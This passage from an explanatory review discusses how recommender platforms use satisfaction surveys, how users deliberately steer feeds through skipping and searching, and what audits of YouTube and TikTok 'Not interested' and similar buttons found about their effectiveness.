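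Social desirability bias also affects these surveys, since people may call a lecture worth their time because it sounds better than a prank video. Asking how *other* people would react to a post can make it easier to be candid, but the platform doesn't learn what the user wants to see. Some people answer without thinking, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that random answers remain an unsolved problem for their model.

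Companies also have their own reasons to prefer one wording to another. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. This may help it demote harmful posts with users' apparent support, but answers to a question chosen this way are weaker evidence that users wanted the change.

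Satisfaction surveys do not measure accuracy. YouTube says that some people may report being very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend them. For news and information, it lets human assessments of reliability override survey answers.

### One video or the whole feed

Survey questions about single items don't measure regret about a whole session. A person can find each of thirty one-minute videos worth watching and still regret the half hour. Bakhshi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own survey.

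Platforms do ask broader questions. In 2023 YouTube asked people what they had noticed on their homepage that day, with options such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations and their own use of the platform, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well both matched their goals. They expect these judgements to be better than immediate ones.

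Broad survey answers are hard to act on because if someone is unhappy with a month of recommendations, the system has to work out which of several thousand videos were responsible. Broad measures also respond very little to changes in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes typically move measures of well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Only the largest platforms can detect effects of this size. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

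### Predicting answers from behaviour

Surveys are meant to correct for what behavioural data misses, but the models that predict survey responses for all users rely heavily on that data. Meta's Reels model takes as inputs the predictions of the main ranking system, which is trained on likes, watch time and similar signals.

The model can learn from the survey answers that people who finish a certain kind of video without sharing it tend to be dissatisfied, and it will then stop counting those full views as evidence of satisfaction. But, as with Netflix's predicted thumbs, it can't distinguish between two people with the same record. If 60% of the viewers with a given record answered favourably, the model will predict 0.6 for all of them, including those who regretted the video.

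One platform at the workshop reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, as with star ratings. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics, and that it might need extra surveys on the subjects where it did badly.

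Bakhshi and colleagues' results suggest how much is lost when a system predicts survey answers instead of collecting them. Using a person's past activity, demographic data and details of the video, they predicted whether the person would come back to watch videos the next day. These predictions were right 78% of the time, and adding the person's actual survey answer about returning raised this to 83%. A live ranking system lacks that answer for almost every video, so it must predict it, largely from data it already has. When the researchers added this prediction to the ranking, the number of sessions per user rose by only 0.030%. This increase is not directly comparable with the gain in accuracy, because the two measure different things and a survey answer captures one moment while a ranking change affects a person's whole feed. However, the change in sessions better reflects what the method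 can do in use.

### Satisfaction, quality and retention

A company that ranks by survey answers may lose some engagement at first, so it will want to know whether people return more often in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reviewed this question using published studies, leaked documents and workshop participants' reports from their companies. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a platform than showing the newest posts first. They also concluded that platforms could retain still more people by adding other signals, including survey answers and measures of quality, which they define as a score that a post receives regardless of who sees it, for instance for being informative or for being spam.

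Many participants had found that lower-quality posts attract more engagement, especially in politics and health, and some of the evidence is public. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found the same pattern in survey answers. Users rated fewer of the most widely seen posts "good for the world" than average, and more of them "bad for the world". In a test that year, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days.

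Promoting quality can reduce engagement in the short term but increase it later. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. Ending either test within a month would have missed the long-term effect. Both tests concerned quality scores that are the same for all users, so they don't show that predicting each person's survey answers has the same effect.

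The review's evidence on surveys and retention was private. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the wording and how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, although their summary presents the benefit without that qualification. The correlation of 0.2 and the finding that five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such models also come from participants' reports. Many of the people involved worked on these systems, and the review openly argues for wider use of them.

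Since then, companies have published several experiments.

| Change tested | Duration | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: training the ranking model on survey answers | 7 days | +0.042% and +0.043% in two parts of the service |
| Meta: ranking partly by predicted intention to return | 14 days | +0.030% sessions per user |
| TikTok: a more accurate model of survey answers | not stated | +0.01% |

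Meta's Reels team also reported better retention but gave no figure. These results support the workshop's claim about the direction of the effect, but the effects are tiny. Meta's 0.030% gain is 300 more sessions per million, with a margin of error from 40 to 560. The TikTok figure measures the gain from improving an existing survey model, which may be smaller than the gain from introducing one.

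The same tests found larger changes in what people said and did about bad recommendations. In Meta's 14-day test, reports of offending content fell by about 1.4% and uses of "not interested" by 2.6%. On Kuaishou, satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9%, and watch time rose by about half a percent. Satisfaction and engagement improved together, unlike in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, where people mostly spent less time on the service but returned slightly more often. Companies may be less willing to launch, or to write about, a change that raises satisfaction but lowers watch time, so the two probably improve together less often than the published tests suggest.

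Bakhshi and colleagues' comparison also gives reason to doubt that retention is a good way to choose between surveys. Only the question about returning significantly improved their predictions of who would come back the next day. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests added almost nothing. A company that wants retention would therefore prefer the question about returning. But the answers to that question, like return visits themselves, can reflect habit as well as satisfaction. Asking whether a video was worth their time at least prompts people to judge whether they should have watched it. Their answers may predict who is still using the service a year later, but the study followed people only until the next day.

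## Behaviour used deliberately to steer a feed

Many users who want a different feed scroll past a video quickly, search for a new topic or let a clip play to the end because they expect the recommender to react. The system records these actions as ordinary behaviour, even though the users intend them as instructions.

The traditional division into explicit and implicit feedback has no category for deliberate steering. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, propose an intermediate category, "intentional implicit feedback", for things people consciously do to influence their recommendations, knowing that the platform may infer their interests from them. The category depends on the person's intention, so the same action may or may not count. Following an account counts if someone does it to make the algorithm show them similar posts, but not if they do it only because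 they admire its owner.

The proposal came from interviews with 34 people in China between December 2022 and April 2023. Most were aged 18 to 25. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 24 used Xiaohongshu (RedNote), an app for sharing pictures and videos.

### What people do and why

Twenty participants ignored posts or swiped past them to influence their feeds, almost as many as the 21 who pressed "Not interested". Nineteen searched for something new, 14 deliberately opened posts, and 12 stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. Only four lingered on posts for this purpose, and two liked posts. One talked loudly about certain topics so that the app would pick them up.

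Li and colleagues also looked at what kind of feedback people used for each purpose. The table shows how often participants linked an action to a purpose, counting each pairing once per person.

| What the person wanted | Intentional implicit feedback | Explicit feedback, such as "Not interested" or blocking |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant recommendations | 18 | 14 |
| More variety | 24 | 5 |
| Less inappropriate content | 2 | 10 |
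| Privacy | 0 | 2 |

The difference between the second and third rows makes sense. A button works well against an offensive post because the user can point to what they object to. Someone bored with their feed may have nothing in particular to reject, but they can search for a subject missing from it. One participant spent more time on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on videos about badminton, which the app had already detected as an interest.

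Some people also swiped because the "Not interested" button seemed too harsh a way to turn down a post. One participant worried that if many users marked a post this way, it might not reach the people who needed it. Another thought that some posts showed "facets of the real world" and did not deserve to be marked, even if the participant found them dull.

The interviews are better evidence of why people steer their feeds than of how many do, because the counts are small and rely on what people remembered and chose to mention. Li and colleagues also recruited partly through participants' acquaintances, which they acknowledge may have favoured educated and heavily engaged users.

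### How common it is

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides some figures from human participants living in the United States, although its main aim was to compare people with simulated copies of them.

| Share of human respondents | TikTok (234 people) | Netflix (392 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Use thumbs or similar buttons to get more or less of something | 53% | 54% |
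| Scroll past unwanted items faster, or change how they interact with other items | 51% | 31% |

The first row shows that about half of these users treat a rating as a request. The second row is harder to interpret, because a person may hurry past a bad video without thinking about the algorithm. The figure for Netflix may be lower because its design gives people fewer items to scroll past.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's beliefs about an algorithm change what they do. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group received neither message. In fact,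 the player picked every song at random, so the songs could not explain any difference between the groups.

Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, those told about listening time rated 6.4, and the third group fell in between. The researchers had also promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more ratings than the rest and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, as if sorting music for the algorithm instead of listening to it.

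Participants might just have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Against this, Cen and colleagues point out that people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions did not mention likes. However, if participants were steering the algorithm to get better recommendations, its description should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and it did not. The experiment therefore shows clearly that beliefs about an algorithm affect behaviour, but less clearly that people were planning ahead.

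When asked afterwards whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, about 47% of participants described doing so in their own lives. This figure is rough because the question suggested examples and the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing more punk. Another liked YouTube videos they disliked, disliked ones they enjoyed, and left the room while videos played, to stop the site from pigeonholing them.

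All this evidence comes from adults. For teenagers, Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, has examined the official feed controls on the five platforms most popular with them: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (November 2026), Moy identified nine common types of control, each available only on certain platforms. Moy considers them quite limited, and writes that there is little understanding of how platforms label content or how the tools change a feed. This may help to explain the appeal of steering by behaviour, since a teenager can swipe past a video on any of these apps without learning a new menu. However, Moy compared features and did not measure how many teenagers steer their feeds in this way.

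### Skipping a video you would enjoy

Cen and colleagues distinguish naive users, who respond to each item in the way that suits them best at that moment, from strategic ones, who also consider what their response will bring later. Let U(Z, B) be the value a user gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B. The naive user picks the B that maximises U(Z, B) each time. The strategic user tries to maximise the expected total over T items:

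U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

The two differ because the second item, Z₂, and all later ones may depend on how the user responded to the first. The strategic user acts on their beliefs about this dependence, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

A person might enjoy a cat video but not want a feed full of them. In an invented example, the first two cat videos in a day are worth 4 points each to this person, any further ones are worth 1 point each, and videos on other subjects are worth 3 points each. One cat video is on the screen today. The person correctly believes that watching it will put 10 cat videos among tomorrow's 20 videos, and that skipping it will keep cats out of tomorrow's feed.

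| | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the cat video | 4 | 2 × 4 + 8 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 46 | 50 |
| Skip it | 0 | 20 × 3 = 60 | 60 |

The person skips the cat video, giving up 4 points today to gain 14 tomorrow. The system records the skip, and if it treats skips as true preferences, it will infer that the person doesn't like cats.

For now this mistake does little harm, because the person gets a better feed than they would by watching. But suppose the company limits each subject to 2 of the 20 places. Watching would then be worth 4 + 2 × 4 + 18 × 3 = 66 points and skipping 60, so the person would now be happy to watch. If the company predicts the effect of the limit from its old records, it will expect the person to skip any cat videos. It may then continue to show them none, which also leaves them no chance to correct the record by watching one.

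### When the algorithm changes

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) generalise this argument in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. In their model, a platform commits to a way of recommending, and the user then decides how to behave, weighing the long-run value of the recommendations against the effort of acting unnaturally.

As long as the algorithm stays the same, steering can benefit both the user and the platform. In one example, a platform recognises only three types of user: those who click on horror films, those who click on comedies and those who click on both. If a horror fan who also likes a few comedies clicks on everything they like, the platform treats them as the third type and fills half their feed with comedies, most of which they would not enjoy. If they ignore the comedies instead, their feed is almost entirely horror. They then click more often, which benefits the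 platform because it earns money from clicks.

The platform may misjudge the effect of a change, such as demoting toxic content, that would push down many of the horror films this person likes. From its records, it infers that they never click on comedies, so it predicts that they will click less. But they could start clicking on comedies instead. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that in some such cases the platform would expect a loss from a change that would bring it a gain. Under certain conditions, even a tiny change to the algorithm can make the prediction almost as wrong as possible. With naive users, by contrast, a platform with a sufficiently detailed model can predict the effect of a change as accurately as it likes.

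These proofs show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They also assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect the problems to get worse if users are mistaken about this, which seems right, since the benefit to both sides depends on whether the user correctly anticipates the platform's response.

The same difficulty affects experiments. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. The company would normally consider this a success, but people may be clicking "like" more often because the recommendations have got worse and they are trying to correct them. The extra likes would then show engagement without satisfaction, as the angry replies on X do.

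A company might respond by relying more on signals that people are less likely to manipulate, for instance by giving likes less weight and dwell time more. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry warn that this leads to a cat-and-mouse game, because users who find out will start to manage their dwell time too. The music experiment supports this warning only weakly. Participants who had heard that listening time mattered varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People may find it harder, or less natural, to control how long they listen than to press a button.

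### Steering by guesswork

Steering a feed by behaviour takes hardly any extra effort, which is its main advantage. People can do it while they scroll, without finding a menu or putting their wishes into words. It can also work quickly. Many participants in Li and colleagues' interviews noticed obvious changes in their feeds after a search.

But users have to guess how the system will interpret what they do. Researchers call these informal explanations of how a technology behaves "folk theories". One participant thought the platform responded to a complaint by showing slightly fewer similar posts, to test whether the user noticed, and reduced them further if the complaints continued. Another believed that a search updated their profile. Both theories are plausible, but neither participant could check.

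Theories about how to steer a feed may hold for one app but not another. On Douyin, swiping away a video leaves a short watch time, which a recommender can easily use. Xiaohongshu's main page shows several posts at once, so ignoring a post means not tapping on it. A system may treat that as very weak evidence, because the user may not have noticed the post. According to Li and colleagues, recommenders often interpret implicit feedback only as a sign of interest. Such recommenders would miss a deliberate refusal.

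An action can also have a stronger effect than the user intended, or the wrong one. A participant who searched for exam centres began to see posts about good-luck rituals, which made them anxious. Another finished one long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. A third had moved on from the anime series *Haikyuu!!* and searched for a new one, but the old series kept filling their feed.

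People may keep a mistaken theory despite such failures. *The Illusion of Control*, a study of feed settings, found that users often blamed themselves when a feed did not meet their expectations, even if the setting they had used worked at random. Someone whose swiping doesn't change their feed may likewise conclude that they should have swiped faster.

Steering also makes people watch themselves. Once they believe that every pause counts, they can't look at something out of curiosity without wondering what will be recommended next. Participants in the music study tried to keep the system from learning from behaviour they hadn't meant as a signal. They reported hurrying past posts in case the algorithm treated a pause as interest, and opening links in a private browser window. Some kept several YouTube accounts, and one participant did so to keep a video sent by a friend from affecting their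 recommendations. Another was often scared to let a friend with different musical tastes search on their phone.

Li and colleagues suggest that platforms check their inferences with users. If someone repeatedly swipes past posts on a subject, the app could ask whether they want to see less of it. This would keep most of the convenience of swiping while replacing much of the guesswork with explicit answers. Each question interrupts the user, however, so an app that asked after every few swipes would lose the convenience that is swiping's main advantage.

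Cen, Ilyas and Mądry would rather reduce the reasons for steering. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by behaving strategically and still get at least a minimum value from behaving naturally. The second condition is necessary because a feed of videos that everyone dislikes would meet the first. They recommend offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. Someone who wants cat videos on some evenings and not on others could then switch feeds, instead of skipping a video they would have enjoyed.

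## Buttons that reject a recommendation

When someone swipes past a video, it's unclear whether they meant to reject it. A "Not interested" button makes the rejection clear but not the reason, which could be the video, its maker, its subject or only its thumbnail. That may be why Facebook has expanded its menu for rejecting posts.

In 2022, when researchers ran the two main audits of such buttons, YouTube users could reject a video in four ways. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were in a three-dot menu beside each recommendation, and the dislike button was on the video's own page. Users could also remove a video from their watch history by opening the history page, finding the video and clicking an X. According to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, YouTube suggested all of these except dislike as ways to manage recommendations.

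YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button reads like a binding control, and users can check whether the channel comes back. "Not interested" and dislike only let users express an opinion, without specifying what YouTube will do in response. When users remove a video from their history, they can see the change on the history page, but the effect on recommendations is harder to predict.

### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

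Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested the four options during people's ordinary use of YouTube. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. For five of the groups, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of the four signals. In the control group, it looked the same but sent nothing. The sixth group had no button.

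Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, and they rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each.

The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a later video a "bad recommendation" if it was too similar to the rejected one. For example, one participant rejected a list of horror films with frightening twist endings, and YouTube then recommended a list of frightening opening scenes from the same channel. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs.

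In the control group, the model classified about 2.3% of pairs as bad. The assistants found much higher rates because they mostly judged pairs chosen to include many likely matches. The table shows their rates, which Tubefilter reported, and the reductions from Mozilla's summary for the public, *Does this button work?* The rates are percentages of pairs, not people.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among the judged pairs | Share prevented |
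|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

If "Don't recommend channel" also prevented 43% of bad recommendations among all pairs, it would cut them from about 23 to 13 per 1,000. Mozilla considered the buttons inadequate because even the best one prevented less than half of bad recommendations.

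The channel button did not block every video from a rejected channel either. Such videos made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1% with the button. In *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla acknowledges that some people may have returned to a rejected channel, for instance through a search, but doubts that this explains every case. The button was also the most effective of the four against similar videos from other channels. YouTube may have treated its use as a broader sign of dislike, or people who saw fewer videos of a certain kind may also have clicked on fewer of them.

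This is a strict way to judge the buttons, because it counts every later video that resembles a rejected one as a failure, whatever the person has watched in the meantime. Someone who rejects one list of horror films may be happy to see another, and Mozilla concedes that one rejection need not suppress a whole topic for good. infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) quotes YouTube's objection that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". The comparison between groups is still fair, because Mozilla applied the same standard to the control group. But users probably didn't mind some of the recommendations that Mozilla counted as bad.

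### An audit with automated accounts

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same four options in August 2022 with automated accounts, 139 of which completed the test. Each account first watched up to half an hour of each of 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), left-wing politics or right-wing politics. It then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single method 40 times.

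Some accounts removed the videos they had watched from their history, or disliked them. Others looked on their homepage for a video on the topic and pressed "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or opened the video and disliked it. If they found none, they refreshed the page. For comparison, one group watched politically neutral news and another only refreshed the page.

The table shows how much of the homepage the topic took up before and after. The last column averages the relative changes for the four topics.

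| Method | Alt-right | Antitheism | Left | Right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Remove from history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike watched videos | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
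| Watch neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

Each percentage comes from about five accounts with ten recommendations each, so one video changes it by two percentage points. Small differences between methods therefore mean little. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only methods that significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics.

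After 40 rounds of "Not interested", no recommendations came from channels the account had rejected, and few came from other channels on the topic. "Don't recommend channel" also removed nearly everything from the rejected channels, but videos from other channels on the same topic kept appearing. A user who wanted to avoid the whole topic with this button would have had to reject its channels one by one.

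None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend more on the current video than on the account's past activity. Mozilla also found that the buttons had less effect beside a video than on the homepage. This is partly reasonable, since someone watching a political video may well want another, but it also means that a rejected subject can return as soon as the person opens one video about it.

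### Why the two audits disagree

"Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's experiment but removed 88% of the videos on a topic in the other audit. One likely reason for the difference is repetition. The volunteers who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, on whatever topics annoyed them, while the automated accounts made up to 40 attempts in a row to remove one topic. If each press removed 5% of the remaining videos on a topic (an invented figure), five presses would remove 23% of them and 40 presses would remove 87%.

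Repetition mattered even more when removing videos from the watch history. The automated accounts had watched 40 videos and removed 40, so they had deleted almost all the evidence of their interest. A volunteer who removed one video may have left dozens of similar ones in place. In Mozilla's example, someone removed a video about what eating raw cookie dough did to a grandmother's bones. For the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos about other medical mishaps with almost identical titles.

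The volunteers also kept using YouTube. They could watch videos like those they had rejected, which would weaken the rejection, or press YouTube's own buttons as well, which would blur the differences between the groups. The automated accounts did neither, so Liu and colleagues could isolate the effect of each button, but these accounts also behaved more consistently than most users would.

The audits also measured different things. If most of the videos that resemble a rejected one come from the same channel, blocking that channel will remove many of them. Blocking a channel will do less against a topic such as left-wing politics, which many channels cover. This helps explain why the channel button came first in Mozilla's experiment and third in the other audit. It can't be the full explanation, because the button also came first in Mozilla's experiment when the researchers counted only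 videos from other channels.

The audit with automated accounts suggests that repeatedly pressing "Not interested" would have helped someone with an unwanted subject on their homepage in 2022. Mozilla's experiment is better evidence of how much the buttons achieved at the rate people actually pressed them. Neither study can show how YouTube responds to the buttons now.

### "Not interested" and skipping on TikTok

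A more recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compares a rejection button with the swipes many people use instead. The researchers built automated accounts for TikTok's mobile app and trained each to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then recorded the viewing data the app sent to TikTok for an account and sent the same data for new accounts. This gave the new accounts identical viewing histories, so any large difference in their later feeds should come from what they did next.

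In a first test, accounts with an interest in cooking each went through 200 more videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it within two seconds, and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from the share in the feed of an account with no interests.

The researchers then ran the comparison five times for each subject. The button reduced videos on the subject significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five. The accounts that used the button watched each video in full before rejecting it. Watching a full video is normally a sign of interest, so TikTok seems to have given the button more weight than the view.

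For the next 200 videos, half of the accounts went back to watching the subject while the others continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a "relapse" if the accounts that resumed watching then saw significantly more of the subject than those that kept rejecting it.

| Runs with a relapse, out of five | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
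| After "Not interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Pressing the button therefore had a lasting effect more often than skipping did. Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has taken up cooking again would be annoyed if TikTok still acted on an old rejection. Someone trying to give up betting might want the rejection to stand even if they watch a few betting videos in a weak moment. The "Not interested" button doesn't let users specify whether a rejection should stand if they start watching those videos again.

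These accounts each had one interest and rejected it every time. They also didn't replace it with a new one, which might have changed their feeds faster. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may get weaker results, and that a statistically significant change can still be smaller than a person expects after pressing a button.

### Buttons that people don't know about

A button can only help people who know it exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who used YouTube, and weighted the 274 usable responses by age and gender to match the country's YouTube users. The second column of the table covers people who knew of the option and had received unwanted recommendations. The third covers those who had also used the option against those recommendations.

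| Option | Knew of it | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Remove from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

44% of YouTube's adult users in the United States did not know about "Not interested", the most effective option in the audit, and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Most people who knew about either button had used it. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that about 46% of people with unwanted recommendations had ever pressed "Not interested" and 28% had ever pressed "Don't recommend channel". Most controls are used by only a few percent of users. These shares are much higher, probably because the survey asked whether people had *ever* used a button.

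Users rated the channel button highest, although it ranked third in the audit with automated accounts. They can easily notice when a channel disappears, whereas a subject fades gradually and may reappear under another name. Their ratings are closer to Mozilla's results, which came from people with ordinary viewing habits, than to the audit's.

One problem is that the buttons are hard to find. In 2020 Superbloom, a design organisation, opened a new YouTube account, mapped every route to its controls, and described the result as a maze of loops and dead ends. TikTok's "Not interested" button is no easier to find, since users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video.

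Mozilla also used its extension to test what happens when rejecting a video takes one click. People with the "Stop Recommending" button gave about 80 pieces of negative feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own buttons. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few extremely active people made the estimate too uncertain. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. Mozilla found no sign that the visible button reduced viewing, which removes one reason a company might have for hiding it. People who install an extension to report videos they regret are probably more willing than most to press such a button.

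### Controls with no effect

Even if more people found the buttons, a company could be misled by asking them whether they were satisfied with the result. The 2018 study *The Illusion of Control* tested a slider for the popularity of the posts in a Twitter feed. A version that only shuffled the posts randomly still raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no slider.

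In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect. Participants browsed a feed of tweets for one minute with a working slider, a random one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. Having a setting raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, and the true figure was very probably below 0.45. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users found a similarly small effect.

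The researchers had four possible explanations for the original result:

- People expect a control to improve the feed, so they feel in charge of it and like it more.
- People enjoy clicking on things, whatever happens next.
- People like having a control available even if they never use it.
- A random order is more varied, so the feed really is better.

The evidence supported only the first. The roughly 30% of people who used the sliders felt more in control, which made them slightly more satisfied. Even the effect on control was modest, since using the random slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not adjust for.

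General research on choice gives another reason to expect small effects. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted.

Even with the smaller effect, satisfaction is not a good test of a control. In the 2025 experiment, people who used the working slider were no more satisfied than those who used the random one, so a company could not have told from satisfaction ratings alone whether its slider worked.

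People can also miss a real effect. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* describes a survey of 2,757 volunteers, in which 39% of those who had used YouTube's controls saw no change in their recommendations, 28% saw a change and 23% had mixed experiences. The volunteers were probably unhappier with YouTube than most users, but their impressions are also compatible with the experiment, because hardly anyone would notice a drop from 23 bad recommendations in 1,000 to 13.

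A better test is to give some people a button that looks the same but does nothing, as Mozilla did, and compare what both groups see afterwards with what they asked for. Users' satisfaction then helps researchers judge whether a measurable change is large enough to matter to the people who wanted it.

### What "See less often" can reveal about other signals

Rejections can also help a company interpret its users' other actions. X's ranking score subtracts points for a predicted "not interested", but its engineers still have to decide how much a like or a reply should count. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer this from the "See less often" button, using three days of data from millions of Twitter users. The data covered notifications in which Twitter's algorithm recommended a tweet, not the main feed.

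"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable. Its method needs an anchor, which is an action whose meaning is almost certain. The paper uses "See less often" and assumes that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. A like would have been a poor anchor because people also use likes to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

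Everyone who presses the button is therefore someone who did not value the tweet. For any action b, such as a reply, this gives

P(press | b) = P(not valued | b) · P(press | not valued, b)

Rearranging gives the probability that a person who took the action valued the tweet:

P(valued | b) = 1 − P(press | b) / P(press | not valued, b)

Twitter can count how often people press the button after replying, but it can't observe the last term, the chance that a *dissatisfied* person who replied will press the button. The method assumes that this chance depends on whether the person clicked on the tweet but not on whether they then liked it or replied to it. It therefore uses one press rate, r, for every action that follows a click.

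To estimate r, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the ones the algorithm had chosen. Clicks on the random notifications therefore show how often people click on tweets they don't value.

Suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications chosen by its algorithm, and people click on 10,000 of them and press "See less often" after 200 of those clicks. (These numbers are invented.) By assumption, people don't value 50,000 of the tweets. If they click on 8% of random notifications, about 4,000 of the 10,000 clicks (8% of 50,000) were on tweets they didn't value. All 200 presses came from this group, so the share of these clicks that led to a press is r = 200/4,000 = 5%.

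| Action | Times taken | Followed by "See less often" | Press rate | Inferred chance that the person valued the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1 − 2/5 = 60% |
| Reply after a click | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1 − 1/5 = 80% |
| Like after a click | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 1 − 0.5/5 = 90% |

People rarely press the button, but a company can use those presses to interpret the behavior of thousands of people who never pressed it. The company can also recalculate how strongly a behavior indicates what people want as their habits change. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, watching one presumably became weaker evidence that a person wanted it.

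The method works only if it correctly describes how one action leads to another. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried three versions. In the first, actions were related only through the value of the tweet. The second included technical requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying. The third also included the fact that people often click on a tweet to find out whether they want to reject it.

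| Inferred probability of value | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
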